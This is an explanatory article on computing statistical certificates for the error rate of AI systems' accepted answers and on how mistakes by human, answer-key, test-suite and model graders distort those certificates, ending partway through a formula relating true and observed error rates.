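# Certifying AI error rates when the correctness labels are noisy or model-generated

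## How an error-rate certificate is computed and what it promises when labels are imperfect

An AI system that answers questions can give each answer a confidence score, release the answers that score well and withhold the rest. Computer scientists call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, and the idea goes back to about the 1950s. More recent work adds a guarantee. It uses a sample of answers marked right or wrong to calculate an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the share of released answers that are wrong. The marks come from human annotators, answer keys, test programs or other AI models, all of which make mistakes that the calculation does not detect.

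Suppose a company runs a language model that answers factual questions from the public, and wants at most 1% of the answers it publishes to be wrong (the *target rate*). It uses a *gate*, a rule that releases an answer only when its predicted chance of being correct is high enough. The released answers are the *accepted answers*, and their share of all answers is the *acceptance rate* (some papers call it "coverage" or "participation"). To find out whether the gate meets the target rate, the company draws 2,000 past questions at random, lets the model answer them, and has a *grader* mark each answer right or wrong. The grader can be a person, an answer key, a test suite or a model. The labeled answers form the *calibration set*. A *certificate* is a statement that, with a stated confidence, the error rate among accepted answers is at most the target rate.

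### From scores to a bound

The procedure starts by scoring each answer. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out all the steps for question answering and use semantic entropy as the score. They sample ten answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how widely the answers scatter over the groups. They treat low scatter as confidence. The score need not be an accurate probability, because the gate only uses it to rank answers. If the ranking is poor, a strict threshold rejects many good answers along with the bad ones, which lowers the acceptance rate but does not make the certificate false.

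The next step is to choose a confidence threshold, say 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 calibration answers pass it and are accepted, and the grader has marked four of them wrong. The *observed error rate* is the share of accepted answers that the grader marks wrong, here 0.4%. The withheld answers are excluded because the target concerns accepted answers only.

Four in 1,000 is comfortably below 1%, but luck could have produced it. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the standard allowance for luck. Write *n* for the number of accepted calibration answers, *k* for the number marked wrong, and δ for the risk of a false certificate that the company will tolerate, here 5%. The bound is the value *b* that solves

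$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta .$$

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors among *n* independent answers if each is wrong with probability *b*. This probability falls as *b* rises, so only one value of *b* satisfies the equation. At any error rate above that value, *k* or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. Software usually computes the value as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

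For four errors in 1,000, the bound is 0.91%, which is below 1%, so the company can issue its certificate with 95% confidence. With a fifth error, the bound would have been 1.05% and the company could not have issued it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a general framework for guarantees of this kind, reaches the same decision through a hypothesis test. If the error rate were exactly 1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain four or fewer errors 2.9% of the time. This is less than 5%, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the rate is above target.

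The choice of bound matters a great deal when the target error rate is low. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) brought this kind of threshold search to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They note that the exact binomial bound, Clopper-Pearson, is the tightest possible in this setting and that formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality only approximate it. For the company's data, Hoeffding gives an upper bound of 4.3%, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.91%. If the grader marks no errors, certifying 1% takes 299 accepted answers with Clopper-Pearson and 14,979 with Hoeffding. The Clopper-Pearson minimum rises to 473 if the grader marks one answer wrong and 913 if it marks four. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, face this minimum when they certify separate groups of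 questions, and they drop groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples. For a 1% target, the cut-off would have to be about ten times higher.

So far the company has tried one threshold, but in practice it will try many, because the lowest threshold that passes releases the most answers. Each extra test is another chance to pass by luck. The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test must meet a δ of 0.25%. The bound for four errors in 1,000 then rises to 1.35%, and the certificate fails. To pass, the sample could contain at most one error. Geifman and El-Yaniv run fewer tests by halving the search range at each step. For 2,000 answers this takes eleven steps, so they divide δ by eleven.

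*Learn then Test* also describes fixed-sequence testing, a remedy that doesn't require dividing the 5% among the thresholds. The company orders the thresholds before it looks at any labels, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. It can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most 5%. At a 1% target, the first threshold on the list must let at least 299 answers through, or its test fails for lack of data and the search ends.

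An implementation can easily omit the stopping rule. Dong and Shinnou prove their theorem for a grid of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided by the size of the grid. In their experiments, they use the undivided δ and appeal to fixed-sequence testing. But their published algorithm runs through every score observed in the calibration set and keeps the last one that passes, without stopping at a failure. Neither their theorem nor the fixed-sequence argument covers that version. The algorithm does report that the risk level is unattainable when no threshold passes, a feature worth copying.

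All of these calculations assume that calibration questions and future questions are drawn independently from the same source, and that the model and gate do not change. The certificate applies to the average error rate over that source. Salem and colleagues found that after a mild shift in the mix of question groups, a single global threshold exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of evaluation trials.

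### High probability and on average

The company's 95% means that if it repeated the whole exercise many times, each with a fresh calibration set, it would end up with both a certificate and an error rate above 1% in at most 5% of the repetitions. This is a guarantee *with high probability*. It applies to the gate the company actually deploys, but it doesn't limit how far the error rate could exceed 1% in those cases.

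Other methods guarantee the error rate *on average*. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) bounds the expected error, averaged over both calibration sets and future questions. An average of 1% could mean that the gate errs 0.5% of the time after nine calibrations in ten and 5.5% of the time after the rest. A company that calibrates once and then serves millions of answers cannot know which of these error rates its gate has.

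The weaker guarantee is easier to meet. For a right-or-wrong loss, the rule in *Conformal Risk Control* amounts to adding one imaginary example, counted as an error, to the sample and checking the resulting rate against the target. At a 1% target, it allows nine errors in 1,000 examples, while Clopper-Pearson allows four. But the proof requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious, and the error rate among accepted answers can rise. This happens if the wrong answers have the highest scores, because a stricter gate then removes correct answers and leaves the wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their rule can miss its target by almost any amount when the loss can rise in this way.

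The miss can also be small and hard to notice. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examine a published rule that chooses the most permissive threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most the target share of accepted answers. They construct a distribution on which, with 25 calibration examples and a 20% target, the error rate is 20.8% by exact enumeration. Every threshold the rule returned had passed on the data, but the guarantee failed because the rule was free to pick the largest one that passed.

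Authors sometimes conflate the two guarantees. Salem and colleagues describe conformal risk control as a Clopper-Pearson procedure whose guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, but that is the kind of guarantee *Learn then Test* gives. Anyone who relies on a certificate has to read the theorem to learn which guarantee it offers.

In the high-probability version, the 5% is a share of all calibrations, including those that end without a certificate, rather than the share of issued certificates that are false. In one of Dong and Shinnou's experiments, with the model Vicuna-13B and a target error rate of 5%, the procedure found no passing threshold in 86 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other 14, the error rate on the test half averaged 5.5%, which the theorem permits. An operator who keeps testing systems that are not good enough will get few certificates, and a large share of them may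 be false.

### What the bound is a bound on

The calculation used only two numbers, 1,000 accepted answers and four marked wrong. The company has shown that its grader would mark at most 1% of accepted answers wrong, which means that accepted answers seldom *disagree with the labels*. The *true error rate*, the share of accepted answers that are really wrong, is a different quantity. It equals the rate of disagreement if every label is a *trusted label*, meaning one that the company takes as the truth for the purpose at hand, usually after careful expert review.

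A grader can make two kinds of error. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers it marks wrong, and the *miss rate* is the share of wrong answers it marks correct. Papers that treat a failure as the "positive" outcome call the false-alarm rate the FPR, and the miss rate is one minus their TPR. The table gives invented counts for the company's 1,000 accepted answers.

| | Grader marks it correct | Grader marks it wrong | Total |
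|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is really correct | 987 | 1 (false alarm) | 988 |
| Answer is really wrong | 9 (miss) | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 996 | 4 | 1,000 |

Here the false-alarm rate is 1 in 988, about 0.1%, and the miss rate is 9 in 12, or 75%. The company sees only the bottom row, computes a bound of 0.91% and issues the certificate. But 12 of the accepted answers are wrong, and with trusted labels the same formula would have given a bound of 1.94%, too high to issue the certificate. The 0.91% is still a correct bound on how often this grader labels accepted answers as incorrect.

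Collecting more labels from the same grader does not help. With 100,000 accepted answers in the same proportions, the bound tightens to 0.43% while the true error rate stays at 1.2%. The Clopper-Pearson formula accounts only for sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows. The grader's rate of mistakes stays the same, so the bound approaches the error rate according to the grader's labels rather than the true error rate.

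To certify the true error rate, the company also needs a bound on the grader's mistakes. The number of answers that are actually wrong equals the number marked wrong, plus the misses, minus the false alarms. If the company knew that misses make up at most 0.05% of accepted answers, it could add this to 0.91% and still certify 1%. If the 0.05% limit came from another sample, the company would also have to add the two bounds' chances of failure. If the grader never misses, no addition to the error rate is needed, because false alarms can only raise the observed rate above the true one, making the certificate more cautious.

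Many methods of correcting for a grader's mistakes assume that its two error rates are the same for every answer, easy or hard, accepted or withheld. Under this assumption, which statisticians call *class-conditional noise*, the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. The assumption is convenient because a miss rate measured on one set of answers then also applies to another.

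### Two early guarantees for language models

The researchers who first applied such guarantees to free-form text had to define "correct" for a paragraph or a medical report, and their papers show how much depends on that definition.

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds sets of answers. The method samples from a language model repeatedly, discards near-duplicates and low-quality samples, and stops once a confidence score for the whole set passes a threshold. The thresholds are chosen with *Learn then Test* and the binomial calculation above. With high probability over the calibration data, the set contains at least one acceptable answer for at least a chosen share of new prompts. This guarantee is weaker than a gate's because the set may hold up to 20 samples in the paper's experiments, and the user still has to find an acceptable one.

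An output counts as "acceptable" if it passes an automatic admission rule. An answer to a trivia question must exactly match a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitalization and punctuation. A news summary must score at least 0.35 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a summary written by a person. Dropping the word "not" from a summary barely changes this overlap. For chest X-ray reports, a model named CheXbert assigns 14 labels to both the generated report and the radiologist's report, and all 14 must agree. The method therefore bounds disagreement between two outputs of CheXbert. It does not count errors in findings that the 14 labels do not cover or that CheXbert mislabels the same way in both reports.

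Quach and colleagues explicitly assume that the admission rule is "a good proxy" for quality. They also show that the guarantee holds for true acceptability if the rule used in calibration may reject acceptable outputs but never admits an unacceptable one. Exact match comes close to meeting this condition when the reference answers are right, but a cut-off on word overlap does not.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, make a single output safer by deleting parts of it. They use GPT-4 to split the output into separate claims. They then score each claim, for instance by how often it recurs in five new answers to the same prompt, and remove the claims that score below a threshold. For each calibration example, they find the lowest threshold such that only supported claims remain at that threshold and at every higher one. They then apply a high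 quantile of these thresholds to new prompts. On biographies, this raised the share of outputs with no unsupported claims from about 30% to 80% and kept around half of the claims.

Here, a claim is supported if it follows from a reference, which can be as broad as everything one can find through Google. According to a footnote in the paper, the guarantee holds for any judge of support, including domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact checker. The two researchers had found extensive errors in earlier factuality labels from crowd workers, so they labeled the outputs for 50 inputs from each dataset themselves, using Google to check the facts. They counted "factual" and "subjective" claims as supported. Their guarantee is therefore that, with the chosen probability, an output will contain only claims that these two people would have accepted as supported. This probability is an average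 over calibration sets and new prompts.

The guarantee is also of a weaker kind that holds only on average. When Mohri and Hashimoto split their data at random 1,000 times, the share of fully supported outputs had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, though much of that variation must come from the test halves having only 25 outputs. The theorem applies only to error rates of at least 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of calibration examples. A 1% target therefore requires at least 99 examples, so fifty carefully labeled inputs would have been too few, however good the model.

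Later work extends the approach but still depends on a reference. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) applies it to chains of reasoning, where the ground truth is a set of claims from which each retained claim must follow. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) mentions newer methods that calibrate when a reasoning model should stop thinking, or when to reject an AI agent's whole course of action. Any certificate about such an agent needs someone or something to judge whether the task succeeded.

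### One certificate, five graders

Return to the company and its four errors in 1,000. The calculation is the same whoever did the marking, and so is the wording, "with 95% confidence, at most 1%". The content changes with the grader. (For the test suite, imagine that the system writes programs instead of answering questions.)

| Source of the labels | What the certificate limits to 1% of accepted answers | A wrong answer that gets through |
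|---|---|---|
| One annotator | Answers this annotator would reject | One that repeats a misconception the annotator shares |
| Majority vote | Answers most annotators from this pool would reject | One whose flaw only a specialist would see |
| Match with an answer key | Answers the matching rule finds different from the key | One that repeats a mistake in the key, or merely resembles it |
| Test suite | Programs that fail at least one of these tests | One that breaks only on inputs the tests leave out |
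| Another model's verdict | Answers this model, with this prompt, would reject | A plausible falsehood that the judging model also accepts |

A majority vote removes some of an individual annotator's chance errors, such as a slip of attention. Quach and colleagues rank direct judgments by real users, or a majority vote under clear and consistent guidelines, as the most reliable admission rule, but an expensive one. Voting does little against a mistake that most voters share. If the public believes something false about a historical figure and the annotators come from the public, three of them will probably accept an answer that repeats the false belief as readily as one would.

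With an answer key, the matching rule matters as much as the key. Quach and colleagues and Dong and Shinnou both test on TriviaQA, a benchmark of trivia questions with reference answers. Quach and colleagues require an exact match, while Dong and Shinnou accept any answer whose sentence similarity to the reference is at least 0.6. An exact match will reject a correct answer that uses a name missing from the key, which is a false alarm. A similarity score may accept an answer that is right except for the year, which is a miss. Certificates from the two rules would therefore bound different error rates on the same questions, and at a target of 1% a handful of such cases determines whether the gate passes. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring marks down correct answers that do not match the reference, and they treat this as "part of the randomness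 in the task". That choice is legitimate for a guarantee about the score, but a company would be wrong to read the guarantee as a statement about correct answers.

Unlike the other graders, a test suite runs the program, so a failure usually points to a real fault in the program or the test. A pass is weaker evidence because it shows only that the program behaved correctly on the tested inputs, and a certificate based on passed tests doesn't cover other inputs.

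Model verdicts are the cheapest labels to collect in bulk, and companies are most likely to be tempted to use them for a large calibration set with a very tight bound. One way to avoid overstating what such a certificate shows is to state exactly what it measures. For example, *Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 method by Jung, Brahman and Choi which Wang and colleagues cite, guarantees a level of agreement between AI judges and humans. This leaves open whether the humans are right. A company can also check this agreement by having people mark a sample of the same answers and counting how often the model's verdict differs.

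## How often correctness labels are wrong

To find out how often a grader is wrong, someone has to review its labels with better information or a stricter check. Researchers often skip this step. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. Of the 61 that used an automated grader to decide which answers were correct, only 14 compared its verdicts with people's. The figures below come from studies that did check, most of them from 2026. False alarms and misses have opposite effects on a certificate, so it matters which kind each study found.

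### Mathematics answers and two model graders

Omni-MATH is a benchmark of 4,428 Olympiad-level mathematics problems, each with a reference answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues audited all of them in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (2026). A PhD-level mathematician read every problem twice, checking whether it included the information needed to solve it and whether a solution could be graded by comparing final answers. The mathematician edited 647 problems (14.6%), for instance to repair formatting or restore missing data, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for exact-answer grading. The tagged problems include 115 that ask for a proof, 61 that came with an image, 54 that ask for an estimate and 25 that are empty, duplicated or otherwise useless.

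Such problems tend to produce false alarms if they are left in the benchmark. GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve 28 of the 61 image problems. One grader marked all 28 replies wrong, and another marked 27 wrong. GPT-5 also gave an estimate that would have earned 18.44 of 20 points under the contest's own rule, but it counted as wrong because it differed from the exact value.

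The audit left 4,181 clean problems. Ballon and colleagues had five leading models solve them and two model graders compare the results with the reference answers. One grader was Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open model that the benchmark's creators trained for grading, and the other was GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The graders disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, or 8.1%, which limits what anyone could certify from either set of labels.

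Two PhD-level mathematicians reviewed 100 of the 338 cases. They found a fault in the dataset in 14 of them: 11 had wrong or incomplete reference answers and three had badly posed problems. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6, although this equals the reference answer, 1/2 + √93/6.

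That example is a false alarm, but Omni-Judge must have made many misses too. GPT-5 solved 83.47% of the problems by Omni-Judge's verdicts and 84.53% by GPT-5 mini's, a gap of only about 44 answers. If both graders returned a verdict on every answer, Omni-Judge was stricter in about 191 of the 338 disagreements and more lenient in about 147. Its errors largely cancelled out, so the two accuracy scores are close even though many of the labels differ.

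Across the 100 reviewed cases, Omni-Judge was wrong in about 86 and GPT-5 mini in about 12. If the sample is representative, Omni-Judge misgraded roughly 7% of all GPT-5's answers and GPT-5 mini roughly 1%. Nine of GPT-5 mini's 12 errors came from faults in the dataset. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (9, 2). GPT-5 gave the full set, but GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because its instructions were to trust the reference answer. The mathematicians reviewed only disagreements between the two graders, so the estimates of 7% and 1% leave out every answer on which both made the same mistake. Ballon and colleagues also didn't check the reference answers systematically.

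The gap between the graders also depended on the problem and on which model answered it. The table gives the accuracy under Omni-Judge's grading minus the accuracy under GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, so a negative number means Omni-Judge was stricter overall.

| Model that answered | Easiest quarter of problems | Hardest quarter | Calculus | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −6.7 | −8.9 | −1.6 |
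| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −9.7 | −11.7 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −12.0 | −9.9 | −5.6 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | +2.3 | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | +3.9 | −3.0 | −1.1 |

Class-conditional noise does not easily explain this pattern. Suppose GPT-5 mini's verdicts are roughly true and Omni-Judge had one fixed false-alarm rate and one fixed miss rate. Models give more wrong answers to harder problems, so misses would become more common and false alarms rarer, and Omni-Judge would look more lenient as difficulty rose. It did for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but it became much stricter for the other three models, so its error rates must have changed with the problem, the model or both. A miss rate measured on one model's answers to easy algebra questions would be a poor estimate of the miss rate on another model's calculus answers.

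Model graders also err in both directions outside mathematics. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, compares two model graders with human annotators. Both graders accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. The answers they wrongly rejected were mostly unexpected ones. Each grader rejected 25–29% of the answers that people considered valid but different from the expected one, and about 5% of the plainly correct ones.

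When the grader is only a matching rule, changing its cut-off can replace one kind of error with the other. Ilia and Aziz compared several rules with human labels of a small Llama model's answers to trivia questions. They scored each rule by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, ranked among the good graders with a cut-off of 0.1 but only among the medium ones at 0.3. Exact match ranked among the bad ones, presumably because it rejects correct answers.

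### Wrong reference answers

When a reference answer is wrong, even a perfect matching rule can mislabel the model's answer. It produces a false alarm if the model answers correctly and a miss if the model gives the same wrong answer.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong references in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of these test whether a model can pick the better of several responses, and three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. Here 114 models took the tests. The chance that model *m* agrees with the reference answer on item *i* is

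$$P(y_{im}=1)=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big),$$

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weakest models agree with the reference at rate *c* and the strongest at rate *d*. If the reference is right, *d* should be close to 1. If it is wrong, stronger models agree with it less often.

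Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and ranked the items by how much better the second curve fits. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, based on the assessments of several strong models. It judged the label wrong for 95% of the 200 top-ranked items. Among all 874 items that the second curve fits better, it judged 81% of the labels wrong or disputable, compared with 3% among the other items. If these judgments are right, between 6% and 7% of the labels in the whole collection are bad.

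Land and Bikel also read flagged items by hand and found three recurring causes. The most common was a mechanical rule for assigning labels. In one benchmark, for example, a response is labeled worse because an error was inserted into it, even when the other response is so terse that a reader would prefer the flawed one. Another cause was copying incorrect labels from older benchmarks. The third was questions with no single best answer, such as those with duplicate options or those whose answer depends on a convention.

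The method finds wrong labels because strong models disagree with them, so most of the label errors it exposes would cause false alarms for those models. However, Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to predict which response people prefer, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them. Each wrong label that such a model reproduces is a miss, because its wrong answer counts as correct.

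Wrong labels are also more common among the answers marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used a human relabeling of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, but for 61% of the 1,892 images on which all 66 classifiers in a group were marked wrong. A company with four marked errors among 1,000 accepted answers should therefore check those four first, since some may well be correct.

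### Test suites

A test suite can pass a wrong program, and it can also fail a correct one if it checks for something the task never mentioned. Researchers have found many errors of both kinds in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI system reads the description of a problem and writes a code change, called a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the original human fix.

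OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests that reject correct patches. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. For example, one test suite imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

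The 59.4% is a share of tasks, not of correct patches. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are likely to be more common among these. If the remaining 362 tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) comes closer to a rate for patches. Two models compared every task's description with its tests, and both flagged the tests for 117 tasks (23%) as too strict. One model then loosened those tests, and 61% of 2,186 failed patches from the benchmark's 30 best submissions passed when rerun. If these patches and all those that passed the original tests were correct, the original tests would have failed about one correct patch in ten. But looser tests also let wrong patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed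 patches for those tasks passed, and many of the ones they inspected missed a related case.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found the opposite error. In its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing who or what wrote them. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency. This overstates how many faulty patches the tests passed, because a maintainer can refuse a working patch for poor style. Other refused patches did not fix the problem or broke something else, so the tests were wrong to pass them.

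The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. This looks far better than OpenAI's figure, but with only 27 problems, the true share of problems where this happens could still be as high as 19%.

Several other groups have rechecked passing patches more strictly. *UTBoost* (2025) and *SWE-ABS* (2026) add model-written tests to the original ones. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write a formal specification of each task's correct behavior, and looks for inputs on which passing patches violate it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three repair systems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) covers repairs to programming-contest solutions, where the tests are designed to catch plausible wrong programs.

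| Source of the figure | Patches that had passed the original tests | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | 216 repairs to contest programs that differed from the reference | 1.85% |
| *What's in a Benchmark?* | Patches by three systems, SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% |
| *UTBoost* | 584 patches for 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS*, as reported by Aggarwal and Hu | Patches from the 30 best submissions, SWE-bench Verified | About 20% |
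| Ma and colleagues | Patches by Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Verified | About 25% |

A miss rate is the share of wrong patches that pass the tests, so it can differ from the shares above, which are out of all passing patches. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patches pass, 200 of those 800 are wrong, and the 200 that fail are all wrong too. A quarter of the passing patches are wrong, but the miss rate is 50%, because 200 of the 400 wrong patches passed. Computing a miss rate therefore also requires the number of wrong patches that failed.

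Datacurve, which makes the coding benchmark DeepSWE, measured both kinds of error on one sample. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew random tasks from DeepSWE and from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The SWE-Bench Pro tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for the DeepSWE tests. Datacurve has an interest in this comparison, and it used another model's verdicts as the standard of truth. Even so, it reported that its own tests rejected correct patches more than 1% of the time.

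OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, counted 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete patches pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%.

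### Graders that contradict themselves

A model grader can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which of two responses was better. Each model judged 29 pairs of responses 50 times per pair. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from a model's most common verdict on the same pair. The flip rate averaged 13.6% at temperature 1, the default setting for randomness in a model's output.

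Flip rates varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but for each model eight of the 29 pairs exceeded 20%, and the highest rate was 56%. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the average flip rates were still 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the most common verdict in five of 20 cases.

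These rates are probably higher than those for correctness labels from a current grader. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses that were hard to rank and shuffled their order between trials, so a bias toward the first response could also cause flips. More recently, Aggarwal and Hu reran a two-model panel, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 138 tasks with identical instructions, and its yes-or-no verdict changed on six (4.3%).

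A random flip in the grader's verdict can produce a false alarm or a miss, but if nearly all accepted answers are correct, nearly all flips will fall on correct answers and become false alarms. Repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict reduces these random errors. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 verdicts matched it 95% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

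### Human annotators

People usually supply the trusted labels in these studies, but they disagree too. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), where *p* is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and *q* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When two people marked the Llama model's answers for Ilia and Aziz, kappa was 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on deliberately ambiguous ones. If right and wrong answers were equally common, the two people would have disagreed on 6% of the trivia answers and 12.5% of the answers to ambiguous questions. In *CulturalRiddles*, kappa for correctness ranged from 0.59 among Ukrainian annotators to 1.00 among Luganda annotators.

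If each answer has one true label, at least one of two annotators is wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Guo reports that two large human relabelings of ImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. They disagree on the other 14%, so their average error rate in judging the original labels is at least 7%. The estimated share of original labels that are wrong is 11.1% in one relabeling and 15.7% in the other.

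Even experts checking a small set of labels can disagree about which ones are wrong. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three of the researchers independently reviewed 127 questions that vision-language models had apparently got wrong, and decided whether the model or the label was at fault. Each pair of reviewers agreed on between 86.6% and 92.1% of the questions. One reviewer blamed a bad or ambiguous label in 17 cases, another in 22 and the third in 26. The sample deliberately included many doubtful labels, so these figures describe hard cases.

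Software engineers show the same inconsistency. METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. The rejections would count as false alarms if the earlier decisions were right, although style again accounts for some of them. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review every task before release, but later reviewers still found flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks.

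More votes can reduce label error when the task is simple. CIFAR-10 is a test set of small images in ten everyday categories, and researchers have collected about 50 human votes for each image. Guo counts a label as wrong if the most common vote is for another category, which is the case for 0.8% of the images.

### Compared with a one-percent target

A 1% error target allows ten wrong answers per 1,000 accepted ones. The CIFAR-10 labels contain about eight errors per 1,000, even though most people find the task easy. GPT-5 mini, by far the better of the two mathematics graders, made about ten visible errors per 1,000 answers. Most of the other figures are several times higher, so label error is often at least as large as the error rate the company wants to certify.

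The company would need to measure false-alarm and miss rates on its own accepted answers rather than copy one of these rates into its calculation. Many of these rates come from questions that researchers chose because models failed them or graders disagreed, and none comes from answers that a gate had accepted. Accepted answers are probably easier to grade on average, but the few wrong ones may be convincing enough that the grader also accepts them.

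## How label errors shift a bound at a one-percent target

The company's upper bound limits how often its grader marks accepted answers as wrong. The gap between that rate and the true error rate depends on the grader's misses and false alarms, and on how many answers are actually wrong. A short formula relates these quantities and shows why a grader that is good enough for a 10% target can be useless for a 1% target.

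### From the true rate to the observed rate

A grader marks an answer wrong in two situations. Either the answer is wrong and the grader catches it, or the answer is correct and the grader raises a false alarm. Write *r* for the true error rate, *m* for the miss rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *q* for the observed error rate. Then

$$q = r\,(1-m) + (1-r)\,f .$$

In the first product, *r* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and 1 − *m* is the share of those wrong answers that the grader catches. In the second, 1 − *r* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *f* is the share of those correct answers that the grader rejects. In the company's invented table of 1,000 accepted answers, 1.2% were wrong and the grader caught a quarter of them, which gives 0.3%. The grader also rejected one correct answer, which adds 0.1% and brings the total to the 0.4% the company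 saw.

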